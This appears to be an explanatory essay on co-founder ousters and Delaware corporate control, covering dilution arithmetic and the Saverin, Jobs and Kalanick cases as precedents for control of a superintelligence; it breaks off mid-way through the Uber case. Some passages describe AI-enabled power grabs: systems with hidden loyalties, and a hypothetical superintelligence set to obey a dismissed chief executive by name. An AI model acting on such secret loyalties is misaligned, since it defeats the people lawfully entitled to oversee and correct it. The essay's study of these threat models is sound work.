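# Co-founder ousters and the consolidation of control in technology companies, as precedents for control of superintelligent AI

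## How control of a company works

A co-founder ouster is the removal of one of a company's founders from office or from control against their will, including a resignation under pressure. Ousters are the most familiar way in which the group controlling a technology company gets smaller. A few people usually start such a company together. Some years later, one of them, a smaller group, or outside investors are often in charge.

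That pattern is relevant to what would happen if a company built a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every field, and the system obeyed whoever controlled it. (Whether it would obey anyone is a separate, unsolved problem.) The founders might go on sharing control, or the group might shrink, perhaps to one person. In an ordinary company, the losers of such a struggle lose a job and some influence, but whoever kept control of a superintelligence might be more powerful than most governments.

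*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines coups, or illegal seizures of state power, as one way a small group could take power with AI. Company founders, by contrast, already hold their power lawfully and mostly fight over it with votes and contracts. Understanding those fights requires a little company law.

### From shareholders to chief executive

Delaware law is the usual reference point because so many American technology companies incorporate there. Every other state has an equivalent of Delaware's central rule, according to Open Casebook, an online law textbook.

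A board of directors manages the company or directs the people who do. Shareholders elect the directors, normally once a year. The directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, who gives orders to the staff and decides what happens to the company's systems. Shareholders have no right to give the staff orders, however many shares they own. They have the most influence at the annual election, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 211*.

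Each step in the chain of control can require only a few people. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets a board act when a majority of its members are present, and a majority of those present decides, unless the company has set a stricter rule. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can carry a vote.

Shareholders with a majority of the votes can also remove directors before their terms end, without giving a reason. The main exception is a staggered board, on which only some of the seats come up for election each year. Shareholders need cause to remove its directors by default. Under the Delaware Code, holders with enough votes to pass a measure can do so by written consent, without a meeting or prior notice, unless the company's founding document rules this out. So a majority shareholder who wants a new chief executive has to go through the board,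 but can replace the directors if they refuse.

Jensen Huang, who co-founded the chipmaker Nvidia and ran it for 33 years, described the same chain in a January 2026 interview. He said that the chief executive, himself included, answers to the board, the board answers to the shareholders, and a chief executive who fails in the directors' eyes has to go. As Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Jensen Huang built Nvidia into a $4 trillion AI giant* (2026), Huang was the largest individual shareholder but owned only about 3.58% of the company, with one vote per share, and Nvidia's bylaws let the board remove the chief executive at any time and for any reason. He could not have changed the board without other shareholders' help. He resigned on November 12, 2026.

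### Owning, voting, sitting on the board, running the place

People use "control" to mean several things that the same people usually hold in a young company but that can later be divided among different people. A hypothetical company illustrates how far this division can go.

Ruth, Omar and Dana start a company. At first, each owns a third of the shares, casts a third of the votes and holds one of the three board seats, and they run the business together. Over the next ten years, Omar and Dana sell all their shares, some to Ruth and some to investors, and the board grows to five members.

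Ruth now owns 51% of the shares but has no votes, because she wanted to stop thinking about the company and put her shares into a voting trust. In a voting trust, a shareholder signs the right to vote over to a trustee for an agreed period. Delaware law allows this if the agreement is in writing and other shareholders can inspect a copy. Ruth would still get 51% of any dividend.

Omar is her trustee. He owns nothing and has no job at the company, but he casts 51% of the votes. That gives him voting control, which means he has enough votes to decide ordinary matters, usually including who sits on the board.

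Dana sold all her shares but kept her board seat, because directors do not have to own shares unless the company's own rules require it. She has one of the five votes on the board and no authority to tell any employee what to do.

Karl runs the company, rather than any of the three. The board hired him from outside as chief executive. He owns no shares and is not a director, but everyone who works there takes his orders.

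Now suppose Dana thinks Karl is wrecking the business. She can't overrule him alone, but she and two other directors can dismiss him that afternoon. Omar, who likes Karl, then signs a consent that removes all five directors and elects five new ones, who hire Karl back. Ruth has the most money at stake, but she can do very little about any of this until the trust ends.

A founder's share of the votes can be much larger than their share of the company. Mark Zuckerberg owns 13.4% of Meta and controls about 60% of the votes, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, because his shares carry ten votes each. This is a dual-class structure, in which different classes of stock carry different numbers of votes.

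The formal chain also leaves out much of how power works from week to week. *Ousted*, a law article by Aran and Pollman on founders who lost the top job, observes that most startup boards seldom hold a contested vote. Directors talk until they agree, and everyone knows who would win if they didn't. Investors often get their way without a vote because a startup that is short of cash needs their next payment and their recommendation to other investors. The article's main finding is that a substantial number of founders have resigned as chief executive under pressure while still holding significant or even controlling votes. Poor results, legal trouble, angry employees and bad publicity can make the job not worth keeping.

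### Charters, duties and the court that enforces them

Most of the rules above are defaults that a company can change in its charter, the founding legal document that its founders file with the state. American lawyers also call it the certificate of incorporation. The charter fixes the classes of shares and the rights of each class, and it limits what the board may do, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 102* explains. A company also has bylaws, which cover more routine matters, such as how it chooses its officers, and may not contradict the charter.

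The Delaware Code gives companies very wide freedom in drafting their charters. A charter can give some shares more votes than others, or require more than a simple majority for a particular decision. It can let one class of shareholders elect its own directors, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause. It can also give one director more votes than another, or transfer powers from the board to someone else. Being a founder carries no special rights, so a founder who wants protection against the other founders has to get it written into the charter or a signed shareholder agreement.

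Directors owe some duties without anyone having to negotiate them. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's guide for general readers, describes two. The duty of care requires directors to make decisions on proper information, though courts step in only for gross negligence. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company and its shareholders ahead of themselves. A director breaches it by doing a deal with the company on unfair terms or by taking unreasonable steps to keep a board seat.

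Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and they acted carefully and in good faith. Because the rule covers the hiring and firing of executives, a dismissed founder who argues only that the board was foolish will lose. The founder has to show that the directors were conflicted or extremely careless, or that the vote was invalid.

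Shareholders who control a company owe duties too, though lighter ones. The Delaware Code counts someone as a controlling shareholder in any of three situations:

- they hold a majority of the votes;
- they have the right to pick a majority of the board;
- they hold at least a third of the votes and have enough managerial authority to be as powerful as a majority holder.

Several founders who agree to act together can count as a single "control group". A controlling shareholder can owe damages for disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal benefit, but not for mere carelessness.

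Under Delaware law, a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder is protected from challenge as a breach of duty if a committee of properly informed, disinterested directors approves it, if disinterested shareholders approve it, or if it is fair. A buyout of the other shareholders must either have both approvals or be fair. Delaware courts used to review major deals of this kind for fairness even when the company had taken precautions. The legislature relaxed the rule in 2025, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the change on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway*, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance reported.

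These duties mostly limit what powerful people take out of a company. They do much less to limit how much power one person has over it. They are owed to the company and its shareholders, so a co-founder benefits from them as a shareholder, and the general public hardly benefits. The closest thing to a public duty is the rule that directors may not have the company break the law to make money.

Delaware's Court of Chancery enforces charters, bylaws and voting agreements. If two people both claim to be chief executive, the court can decide which of them holds the office. If a company has gone 13 months without electing directors, a shareholder can ask the court to order an election. Under the Delaware Code, the court can also appoint a custodian to run a company whose directors are deadlocked and whose shareholders can't break the tie, which is a real possibility when two founders each own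 half the shares. Founders can rely on their bargains with one another largely because of this outside enforcement, meaning the power of courts, regulators or governments to make members of a group keep their agreements.

### Access to the system

In a company with a superintelligence, practical access to the system and its instructions would be a fifth kind of control, one that company law has no category for. Some people would be able to use the system, and a smaller number would be able to change what it is told to do and whose orders it follows. The smaller group could cut everyone else off.

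Suppose the invented company now has a superintelligence. Mei is an engineer with no shares, votes, board seat or managers under her, but hers are the credentials that can change the system's standing instructions. When the board dismisses Karl in an ordinary company, he loses his power because many people act on the news. Staff stop taking his calls, someone closes his accounts, and the bank removes him as a signatory. But if Mei had earlier set the system, at Karl's request, to obey him by name no matter who was chief executive, it would keep working for him even after the board had validly dismissed him.

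*AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of its report by Davidson and colleagues, describes three risks. The first is an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders. The second is loyalty that someone has hidden in the system and that others would struggle to detect. The third is a few people having exclusive access to the capabilities a coup would need. The summary lists the leaders of frontier AI projects among the people most likely to attempt a coup, along with heads of state and military officials.

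No company has had a system like this, so the argument rests on reasoning about how authority works and not on any case. The links in the chain do seem to hold because people carry out the decisions made above them. The Court of Chancery could rule that Karl was no longer chief executive and punish him for contempt if he ignored an order, but that too depends on people who can make him comply. The informal pressures that Aran and Pollman describe might also weaken if the system could do the work of the employees who would otherwise threaten to leave. How much founder disputes can teach us about superintelligence therefore depends on whether access to the system would follow formal office. The history applies fairly directly if the system obeys the person the board appoints. If it obeys someone else, a founder could win every vote and still lose control.

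### How a founding group gets smaller

Control of a company can pass from a group of founders to fewer of them in several ways, often more than one at once. When the company issues new shares to other people, a founder's percentage of it falls, which is called dilution. Under Delaware law, founders have no right to buy their portion of the new shares unless the charter grants it. A board can dismiss a founder from an executive job, and shareholders can vote a founder off the board. Super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares of the same economic value, can give one founder most of the votes, so the others can be outvoted even though they keep their economic stake. Some founders leave by choice, and control passes to those who stay. In a company with a superintelligence, a founder could also lose access to the system while keeping their shares, board seat and title.

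## How dilution cuts a co-founder's stake

Dilution takes no shares away from anyone, but it makes the same number of shares a smaller part of the whole. If a founder owns a fraction s of a company's N shares, and the company then issues m new shares to others, the founder's new fraction is

sN / (N + m)

A founder with 30 of a company's 100 shares owns 30% of it. After the company issues 50 more shares to other people, the founder has 30 of 150, which is 20%.

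Rearranging the formula gives m = N(s/t − 1), the number of new shares needed to cut a stake from s to a smaller fraction t. For a fall from 24% to 10%, s/t is 2.4, so the company has to issue 1.4 new shares for every existing one, and the new shares then make up 58% of the total. Investors in an early funding round more often buy about a fifth of a company, so a drop from 24% to 10% in one step is unusual, and it matters who got the new shares.

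### Ordinary and selective dilution

In an ordinary funding round, an investor buys new shares and every existing holder's percentage shrinks by the same factor, N/(N + m), where N is the number of existing shares and m is the number of new ones. Suppose three founders own 50%, 30% and 20% of a company, and an investor buys new shares amounting to 20% of the enlarged company. The founders now have 40%, 24% and 16%. The largest founder still owns two and a half times as much as the smallest. But power among them can shift a little, because the largest founder could block any majority vote alone with 50% and can't with 40%. These factors multiply over repeated rounds, so after three rounds of this size, each founder has about half their original percentage.

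Ordinary dilution also costs a founder no money if the price is fair. If a company with N shares is worth V, each share is worth V/N, and an investor pays mV/N for m new shares. That cash raises the company's value to V + mV/N. A founder who owned a fraction s of the company now owns a smaller fraction of a larger amount, and the stake is still worth sV.

In selective dilution, some founders receive new shares and at least one does not. A founder who holds a fraction s of the N existing shares and gets r of the m new ones ends up with (sN + r)/(N + m), and keeps the same percentage only if r = sm. For example, if three founders have 100 shares each and the board issues 75 new shares to each of two of them, those two end up with about 39% each and the third with about 22%. If the two paid nothing for the new shares, the third founder has lost a third of the value of the stake to them.

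A company can reduce a co-founder's stake by issuing new shares to the other founders, without dismissing the co-founder or buying them out. A board majority can issue the shares if the charter authorises enough of them, and if it doesn't, holders of a majority of the votes can usually raise the limit. There can be honest reasons for this, since founders often divide a company in its first weeks, before anyone knows who will do the work, and those who stay may deserve more than the original split gave them. But the founders who receive the new shares often help decide how many they deserve.

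### Eduardo Saverin at Facebook

The best-known case is Facebook's. Its first owners were the Harvard students Mark Zuckerberg, who wrote the original code, and Eduardo Saverin, who put up the first money. In April 2006, Zuckerberg was questioned under oath by a lawyer for ConnectU, a company whose founders accused him of stealing their idea. He testified that before the site launched on February 4, 2004, he and Saverin had agreed that he would own two-thirds of the business and Saverin one-third (*Zuckerberg Deposition*, 2006). The agreement was informal because they had not yet formed a company. Saverin's job was to help set the company up, get it financed and handle the business side.

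Another student, Dustin Moskovitz, joined around the middle of February to set up databases for new schools, and soon began fixing bugs too. The split became 65% for Zuckerberg, 30% for Saverin and 5% for Moskovitz. Saverin gave up 3.3 percentage points and Zuckerberg only 1.7, although Zuckerberg had owned twice as much. Zuckerberg did not think anyone had formally written down the split. He also couldn't remember whether Chris Hughes, the spokesman, had a percentage or just a cut of the revenue.

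Accounts seem to agree on Saverin's early stake. *Defendant Eduardo Saverin's Memorandum in Support of His Motion to Dismiss* (2007), which his lawyers filed in a later ConnectU case, summarises ConnectU's allegations that he got a third of an informal partnership in January 2004 in connection with a $1,000 investment, and that he had sued for 30% of Facebook. Accounts vary more on how much money he put in. *Eduardo Saverin's Settlement After His Lawsuit Against Facebook* (Hill-Gray, 2022) gives $15,000, and the founders later fought over about $20,000. These figures could be running totals at different dates.

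In April 2004 the three formed a limited liability company in Florida. Zuckerberg and Moskovitz then moved to Palo Alto to work on the site, while Saverin went to New York to intern at the bank Lehman Brothers. He was still responsible for finding funding and a business model, and the arrangement went badly.

Zuckerberg and Saverin each accused the other of misusing the company's money, in claims that VentureBeat quoted from *02138*, a Harvard alumni magazine. Zuckerberg said Saverin tried to hijack the company by freezing its bank account when it badly needed cash, and that he kept it alive with money his parents had saved for his tuition. Saverin said he had put in about $20,000 of his own as seed capital because Zuckerberg promised to match it, but that Zuckerberg never did and spent Saverin's money on personal expenses. According to Hill-Gray, Saverin also ran unauthorised advertisements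 on Facebook for his job site, Joboozle, and it was hard to get him to sign papers for funding and for a planned reorganisation in Delaware.

The company needed Saverin's signature, so he could delay it from New York. In an instant message to a confidant, Zuckerberg proposed moving the intellectual property to a new company and wrote, "I'm just going to cut him out and then settle with him."

#### The new company and the agreement

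Later in 2004, a new Delaware corporation acquired the Florida company. By Hill-Gray's figures, Zuckerberg got 40% of it, Saverin 24%, Moskovitz 16% and the investor Peter Thiel 9%. The remaining 11% went into a pool of options for future employees.

Saverin lost nothing to his co-founders in this reorganisation, at least in shares, though people often describe it as the moment Zuckerberg cheated him. Thiel and the option pool took 20% of the company between them, and Saverin's stake fell from 30% to 24%, exactly as ordinary dilution of that size would predict. The same dilution would have reduced Zuckerberg's stake from 65% to 52% and Moskovitz's from 5% to 4%. Zuckerberg instead ended up with 40% and Moskovitz with 16%, so Moskovitz's extra 12 points came from Zuckerberg.

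The journalist Nicholas Carlson, who published some of Zuckerberg's emails in 2012, reported that Saverin signed a shareholder agreement on October 31, 2004, that gave him 3 million shares in the new company. In exchange, Saverin handed over his intellectual property and let Zuckerberg vote his shares. With his own 40% and Saverin's 24%, Zuckerberg controlled 64% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary vote. He also became the only director. Saverin could no longer stop the company from issuing shares, as either a director or a shareholder.

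#### The nine million shares

In January 2005, the company issued 9 million new shares. By Carlson's account, about 3.3 million went to Zuckerberg and about 2 million each to Moskovitz and Sean Parker, a co-founder of the music service Napster who was helping to run Facebook. Saverin received none, and this selective dilution cut his stake to below 10%.

Zuckerberg's emails to his lawyer suggest that he intended the result. Business Insider reported that he asked whether they could dilute Saverin to 10% "without making it painfully apparent to him". In an email reprinted by Gizmodo, Zuckerberg wrote that he and Parker had agreed on a price of half a cent per share, which they could "maybe almost justify". All 9 million shares would have cost $45,000 at that price. Thiel had put in $500,000 a few months earlier and held about 9%. Investors usually pay more per share than staff do, because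 their shares carry extra rights, but this gap was very large. Carlson reported that the lawyer warned Zuckerberg that the grants would dilute only Saverin, who might claim a breach of duty.

The reported share counts aren't quite consistent. If Saverin's 3 million shares were 24% of the company, the company had 12.5 million shares, and issuing 9 million more would have left him with 14%. Reducing his stake to 10% would have taken 17.5 million new shares. Perhaps the company issued other shares around the same time, or one of the counts is wrong. Zuckerberg's mention of 10% is probably the best evidence of what he intended.

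#### The lawsuits and the settlement

Facebook probably sued Saverin first, although Hill-Gray writes that Saverin sued shortly after Zuckerberg fired him in April 2005. In a court filing, ConnectU (2007) cited the California case as *Facebook, Inc. v. Eduardo Saverin*, which makes the company the plaintiff, and according to the account VentureBeat quoted, Saverin countersued.

Saverin argued that the 2005 share purchase was invalid and that Zuckerberg had misused Saverin's money after making a promise he didn't keep, in effect accusing him of fraud. He wanted the 30% he had held in the old Florida company, not the 24% he had received in the Delaware one. To give him that, a court would have had to undo the reorganisation as well as the share issue, or find that he had a right to protection from dilution. He had also signed the October agreement, which was an obvious problem for his case.

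Facebook's complaints about Saverin might well have justified dismissing him, and if he froze the account without good reason, the company could have claimed damages. The complaints do less to justify diluting his stake. He already owned his shares, and nothing in the known terms made them depend on good behaviour or on moving to California. Zuckerberg was also the sole director and was issuing shares to himself, so the business judgment rule would not have protected him, and a court would probably have made him show that the deal was fair.

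The two sides settled on private terms, so no court decided the matter, and Saverin signed a non-disclosure agreement. He reportedly ended up with 4% to 5% of the company, and Vator put his holding at 5% shortly before Facebook listed its shares in 2012. Hill-Gray's figure of $5 billion for the settlement is roughly what 5% was worth at the listing, when estimates valued the company at $100 billion. The stake was worth far less when he settled. Later funding rounds had diluted everyone by 2012, so it's unclear from the 5% whether the settlement gave him new shares or only confirmed old ones.

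| Date | Zuckerberg | Saverin | Moskovitz | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch, early 2004 | 67% | 33% | none | none | *Zuckerberg Deposition* |
| After Moskovitz joined, probably February 2004 | 65% | 30% | 5% | Hughes uncertain | *Zuckerberg Deposition* |
| After the Delaware reorganisation, late 2004 | 40% | 24% | 16% | Thiel 9%, option pool 11% | Hill-Gray |
| After the issue of 9 million shares, January 2005 | unknown | under 10% | unknown | unknown | Hill-Gray |
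| Before the listing, 2012 | not given | 5% | 6% on leaving in 2008 | Parker 4% | Vator |

Saverin got back some credit as a co-founder as well as the shares. Zuckerberg had named him as a co-founder under oath in 2006, but when Gawker published *Court talk sheds light on Facebook founder fight*, Saverin was missing from the list of founders that Facebook had given the site that July. Facebook listed him as a co-founder again after the settlement.

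He did not regain any say in who ran the company. Outside enforcement worked for him because the threat of a judgment made Facebook pay, but it took years and the payment was in shares. That is a decent remedy when mostly money is at stake. If a founder used dilution to take sole control of a superintelligence, an excluded co-founder might win a similar settlement long after share ownership had stopped mattering.

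### What would have protected him

The most direct protection a founder can negotiate is a pre-emption right, which lets a shareholder buy enough of each new issue to keep the same percentage. If a company with N shares issues m more, a holder of fraction s can buy sm of them and will then own (sN + sm)/(N + m) = s of the company.

A shareholder has to buy new shares to keep their stake under a pre-emption right. Keeping a 24% stake through a $10 million funding round costs $2.4 million, which few recent students have. But 24% of Facebook's 9 million new shares, at half a cent each, would have cost Saverin $10,800. The less insiders charge themselves for new shares, the less the right costs to use, so it works well against cheap issues to insiders. It might still have failed to protect Saverin, because such rights commonly exempt shares given to staff, and Facebook could have argued that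 the grants to Moskovitz and Parker were pay. Saverin seems to have had no such right, since the company issued the shares without offering him any.

Anti-dilution terms usually protect investors only against a later sale at a lower price, by letting their preferred shares convert into more ordinary ones. The common "weighted-average" version multiplies the old conversion price by (A + B)/(A + C), where A is the number of shares before the sale, B is the number the new money would have bought at the old price, and C is the number the company issued. Suppose an investor paid $1 a share, there are 10 million shares, and the company sells 5 million more at 20 cents, raising $1 million. The conversion price falls to $1 × 11/15, or about 73 cents, and each of the investor's shares now converts into about 1.36 ordinary ones. A "full ratchet" would cut the conversion price to 20 cents, so each share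 would convert into five.

Founders normally hold ordinary shares and rarely get these terms. A founder could ask for a guaranteed percentage instead, but the other shareholders would then have to absorb the founder's part of the dilution. If Saverin had been guaranteed 24% and a new investor took 20%, the other existing shareholders' combined stake would have dropped from 76% to 56%, a fall of about 26% instead of the 20% under ordinary dilution. Few investors would accept that for long. Zuckerberg later protected his votes rather than his percentage, including through a 2016 plan for non-voting shares. According to a shareholder complaint reported by Courthouse News, the plan would let Facebook issue stock without diluting his voting power.

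A board seat would have given Saverin notice of the share issue and a vote on it, though two founders on a board of three could have approved the shares over his objection. Even then the seat would have helped him, since Zuckerberg was evidently anxious that Saverin might notice what was happening. A charter clause requiring Saverin's consent to new shares would have been much stronger, but it would also have let him hold up every funding round, which Zuckerberg was already complaining about.

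A vesting schedule would have been a fairer way to deal with a founder who stopped contributing. Founders on such a schedule earn their shares over time, typically four years, with nothing earned until the end of the first. If Saverin's 24% had vested monthly from February 2004, he would have earned 14 of 48 months' worth by April 2005, or about 7% of the company before later funding rounds. That is close to what he was left with, but he would have agreed to the terms in advance, and the same schedule could have applied to Zuckerberg.

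Separate legal advice might have got Saverin some of this. A company's lawyer acts for the company, and Zuckerberg was asking the lawyer how to dilute Saverin discreetly. It isn't clear whether Saverin consulted his own lawyer before he signed away his votes. A good lawyer would at least have asked for a pre-emption right in return, and Saverin could have held out for it in October 2004 because Zuckerberg still needed his signature.

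## How boards and investors remove a founder

Facebook cut Saverin's stake by issuing new shares. A board can also remove a founder from their job without changing their shareholding. Removal is quicker and needs fewer people.

### Meetings, votes and secrecy

Directors of a Delaware company normally have to meet to dismiss a founder who sits on the board, because they can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing, and the founder won't. Under most companies' bylaws, the chair, the chief executive or a certain number of directors can call a special meeting. If the founder is both chair and chief executive, the other directors have to call the meeting together or wait for the next regular one.

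Directors are entitled to notice of a special meeting, so the founder usually finds out that something is going on. The organisers therefore sound out the other directors first, one at a time. They hold the vote only once they have a majority, which is four on a board of seven with everyone present, because a founder who survives a vote will know who the opponents are.

Any of these conversations can leak. If each has a one in ten chance of alerting the founder, four conversations will all stay secret about two times in three, and ten only about one time in three. A founder with a few days' warning can lobby anyone undecided or appoint friends to any empty board seats the founder has the right to fill. With enough votes, the founder can replace the directors before they meet.

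Founders often lose their duties some time before they leave. One reason is that directors normally have no legal power to expel a fellow director, so a founder whose job is taken away by a board acting alone can still attend its meetings. A reorganisation is also easier to get votes for than a dismissal. Founders left without staff or information have little reason to stay, and if they resign, the company avoids a fight over dismissing them.

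### Apple in 1985

Steve Jobs, Steve Wozniak and Ronald Wayne founded Apple in 1976, according to DW. Wayne gave up his 10% share within two weeks, for $800. Apple was still a partnership, so he could have been personally liable for its debts. According to Newsweek's *Showdown in Silicon Valley*, Wozniak, who designed the first Apple computer, had drifted away from the company years before he cut his last ties with it in February 1985, complaining that it had lost its soul. His departure left Jobs as the only founder still at Apple.

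Jobs was Apple's largest shareholder but was far from having voting control. Apple issued 16.64 million shares to its founders in 1977, and by September 1980 it had 48.4 million shares outstanding, according to its 1980 filing with the SEC, the American securities regulator. Even if the founders had kept every share, they would together have owned only about 34% by then. By June 1985 Jobs held about 7 million shares, or 11.3%, as Bellew reported in *Apple Realigns Operations to Cut Costs, Bolster Stability* (1985).

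Jobs was chairman of Apple's board and general manager of the division that made the Macintosh. The chief executive was John Sculley, whom Jobs had persuaded to leave the presidency of Pepsi-Cola USA in 1983. Jobs therefore reported to Sculley as a division manager while chairing the board that supervised Sculley.

#### The board's decision in April

The fullest account from the time is Uttal's *Behind the Fall of Steve Jobs* (1985), which relies on anonymous participants. Macintosh sales had fallen well short of plan, the division was months late with important parts, and Jobs and Sculley had started to quarrel. The directors, including the venture capitalist Arthur Rock, had been pressing Sculley since December to assert himself.

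At a board meeting on April 11, the directors again told Sculley to make it clear that he was the chief executive. Sculley replied that this was hard when one of his managers was also the chairman. The board then resolved that Jobs would give up the Macintosh division. Cult of Mac's *Today in Apple history* reports that Sculley threatened to resign unless the directors did this, and that the meeting began on April 10 and continued for several more hours the next day. Uttal doesn't mention this threat, but it would fit with what Sculley reportedly told the board.

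Nobody set a date for Jobs to stop managing his division. Sculley thought he was phasing Jobs out, while Jobs treated the delay as a reprieve. They had already been courting Jean-Louis Gassée, the head of Apple France, as the next manager, and Gassée wanted a written guarantee of when he would take over. This outraged Jobs, who seems to have been having second thoughts about giving up the job.

#### Jobs tries to remove Sculley

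In May, Jobs started telling friends that the board would have to choose between him and Sculley. He sounded out some directors and several members of Apple's executive committee. Then he asked his four top aides whether they would stick with him if they had to choose. They said yes, Uttal reported, "but with more reluctance than enthusiasm". On Thursday, May 23, the aides urged him to fight and proposed calling the directors one by one.

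By then at least nine people knew about the plan, and Sculley heard of it almost immediately. At nine the next morning he confronted Jobs in front of the executive committee and declared that he was the one running Apple. The committee spent three hours looking for another role for Jobs but did not find one.

The leak probably didn't decide the outcome, though. One director had already told Jobs that the board supported Sculley, and there is no sign that Jobs ever had a majority. Over the holiday weekend, Jobs asked Sculley for some kind of operating job. That Monday he gave a dinner for Mike Markkula, a director and former Apple president who owned 9% of the stock, but Markkula said little. Even with Markkula's shares, Jobs would have had only about 20% of the votes, so he mainly needed Markkula to persuade the other directors.

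Sculley told Jobs by telephone on May 28 that the new organisation had no operating role for him. Apple announced the reorganisation on May 31. It abolished the separate product divisions, so Jobs's old job no longer existed. He kept the title of chairman.

#### From chairman to nothing

That summer Sculley told securities analysts that Jobs had no part in running Apple, then or in the future, though he was still chairman, according to coverage reprinted in Technologizer's *Steve Jobs Steps Down the First Time* (2011). Jobs compared hearing this to a punch in the stomach. He said he respected Sculley's right to make the decision, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. Jobs began selling shares and by September had raised about $18.5 million, cutting his stake to about 9%, according to *Steve Jobs vs. Apple* (Wise, 1985).

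On September 12, 1985, Steve Jobs told Apple's board that he was starting a new company and offered to resign as chairman. The directors asked him to wait a week. They considered buying 10% of the venture until he called John Sculley, Apple's chief executive, at seven the next morning with the names of five Apple employees he was taking with him. Apple's executives then discussed forcing him off the board.

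Jobs resigned before Apple could remove him. In his resignation letter of September 17, *I am but 30 and want still to contribute and achieve* (1985), he wrote to Markkula that the reorganisation had left him with "no work to do and no access even to regular management reports". He also asked Apple to make clear that the decision was his own. According to Eckhouse's *It's Final* (1985), Apple sent the letter back because he had resigned as chairman without mentioning his seat as a director, and accepted a second attempt on September 19.

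Later accounts often treat these events as one. Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal*, describe Jobs as co-chief executive and say that he quit immediately after the board sided with Sculley, while noting that others say he was fired. The 1985 reports don't call him co-chief executive, and he left more than five months after the board's decision. He was ousted when he lost the Macintosh division. His resignation in September was closer to voluntary, though four months without work or information had plainly contributed to it.

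### Jobs returns in 1997

Jobs's new company was NeXT, which made computers and later only software. Apple had failed to finish its own new operating system, so in December 1996 it agreed to buy NeXT for $377.5 million in cash and 1.5 million Apple shares. Jobs received the shares and about $100 million of the cash, Schlender reported in *Something's Rotten in Cupertino* (1997).

Gil Amelio, who had been Apple's chief executive for less than a year, did not want Jobs on the board and made him a special adviser instead. Jobs had no office, no vote on the board and no authority over anyone, but he visited or telephoned Amelio several times a week. In a reorganisation on February 4, two of Jobs's former NeXT managers took over software and hardware engineering from an executive who had argued against using NeXT's system. Jobs's friend Larry Ellison, head of the software company Oracle, said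 publicly that he could raise the money for a takeover in a week. Apple also made Wozniak an adviser, but Schlender thought this largely cosmetic, since Wozniak was spending most of his time teaching school.

On July 6, after another bad quarter, the Apple director Edgar Woolard phoned Amelio and told him to step down, according to Cult of Mac, which adds that Jobs denied being behind it. Months earlier, Schlender had wrongly judged the board too passive to replace Amelio with Jobs. Apple's *Form 10-K/A*, an amended annual report, dates Amelio's resignation as an executive to July 8 and records a severance payment of about $6.7 million, of which $1.5 million went directly to repaying a debt he owed Apple.

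On August 5 Jobs, Ellison and two other executives joined Apple's board, and only Woolard and Gareth Chang stayed from the old one. Markkula, who had been on the board throughout the 1985 dispute, resigned with two others. Apple (1997) noted that Amelio and another director had already left. Bill Campbell, one of the new directors, had attended the three-hour meeting in May 1985 but had not felt able to back either side.

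The board had staggered two-year terms, so shareholders could have replaced only about half of it at one annual meeting. Resignations were much faster. Jobs seems to have negotiated them, since Cult of Mac quotes him as later telling his biographer that he had "agreed" to keep Woolard and Chang. In September the new board made him interim chief executive.

Jobs had almost no votes throughout his return to power. He had sold the shares he got for NeXT because he had given up hope that the board would act, and by August 1997 he held a single symbolic share, Business Standard reported. When he lost control in 1985, he had held about 7 million. The directors at that time thought Apple would run better without him, but by 1997 the board had no one else left to try. When nobody has a majority of the votes, the directors' opinion of who can run the company counts for more than any founder's stake.

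### Uber in 2017

Travis Kalanick, co-founder and chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, was much better protected than Jobs had been. Most of the details come from the *Verified Complaint* (2017) that Benchmark, an investor, filed when it sued him, so the account of his conduct gives only one side. The complaint's figures for shares and board seats are more reliable, because the charter and a signed voting agreement fixed the seats.

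Kalanick owned about 10% of Uber and had about 16% of the votes. Benchmark, a venture capital firm, owned about 13% and had about 20% of the votes. His real strength was in the right to choose directors. Amendments in June 2016 had enlarged the board from eight voting seats to eleven, and the main shareholders had promised to vote for directors as follows:

| Who chose the director | Seats |
|---|---|
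| Holders of most of the Class B shares | 4 |
| Kalanick personally | 3 |
| Benchmark | 1 |
| TPG, an investment firm | 1 |
| Expa-1, for co-founder Garrett Camp | 1 |
| Reserved for the chief executive | 1 |

According to Benchmark, Kalanick and his allies held most of the Class B shares when the shareholders agreed to this, so they could fill seven of the eleven seats, even without Camp's. Kalanick had left his own three empty. If the other directors had voted him out, he could have appointed three new directors, and his allies could have replaced several others. Axios' *Uber after Travis* similarly said at the time that he controlled the board as long as Camp and Ryan Graves, another early executive, stayed loyal.

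#### The letter

By June 2017, the self-driving car company Waymo was suing Uber over stolen trade secrets, and federal prosecutors were investigating software that Uber had used to hide its cars from officials. A law firm had also investigated sexual harassment at Uber. The firm's first recommendation, which Uber published on June 13, was to review Kalanick's responsibilities and give some of them to other people.

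Kalanick had already told Uber that he was taking indefinite leave after a boating accident on May 27 killed his mother and badly injured his father. The Taipei Times (2017) reported that, in his court filing, he said the board, including Benchmark partner Bill Gurley, had assured him he could return as chief executive when he was ready. Like Jobs, he had stopped running the company day to day before anyone demanded his exit, but he had chosen the leave himself and was still interviewing candidates for senior jobs.

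He was in Chicago for those interviews on June 20 when two Benchmark partners paid him a surprise visit at his hotel, according to Isaac's *Inside Travis Kalanick's resignation as Uber CEO*. They brought a letter on behalf of five investors, who wanted him to resign by the end of the day. Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019) reproduces it. The investors asked for four things:

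- his immediate and permanent resignation as chief executive;
- independent directors in two of his three empty seats, with the third for himself;
- a search for a new chief executive, led by the board;
- an experienced chief financial officer, which Uber had lacked for more than two years.

Kalanick signed a resignation letter that evening. The board had not voted, and most of Uber's other investors learned what was happening from the press, Axios reported. Secrecy was probably essential, because with a week's notice Kalanick could have filled his three board seats and secured the support of Camp and Graves.

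#### What leverage the investors had

The five investors had about 40% of the votes and 28% of the stock. Even a majority would not have let them choose most of the directors, because the charter and the voting agreement gave those seats to other people. So they needed Kalanick to resign.

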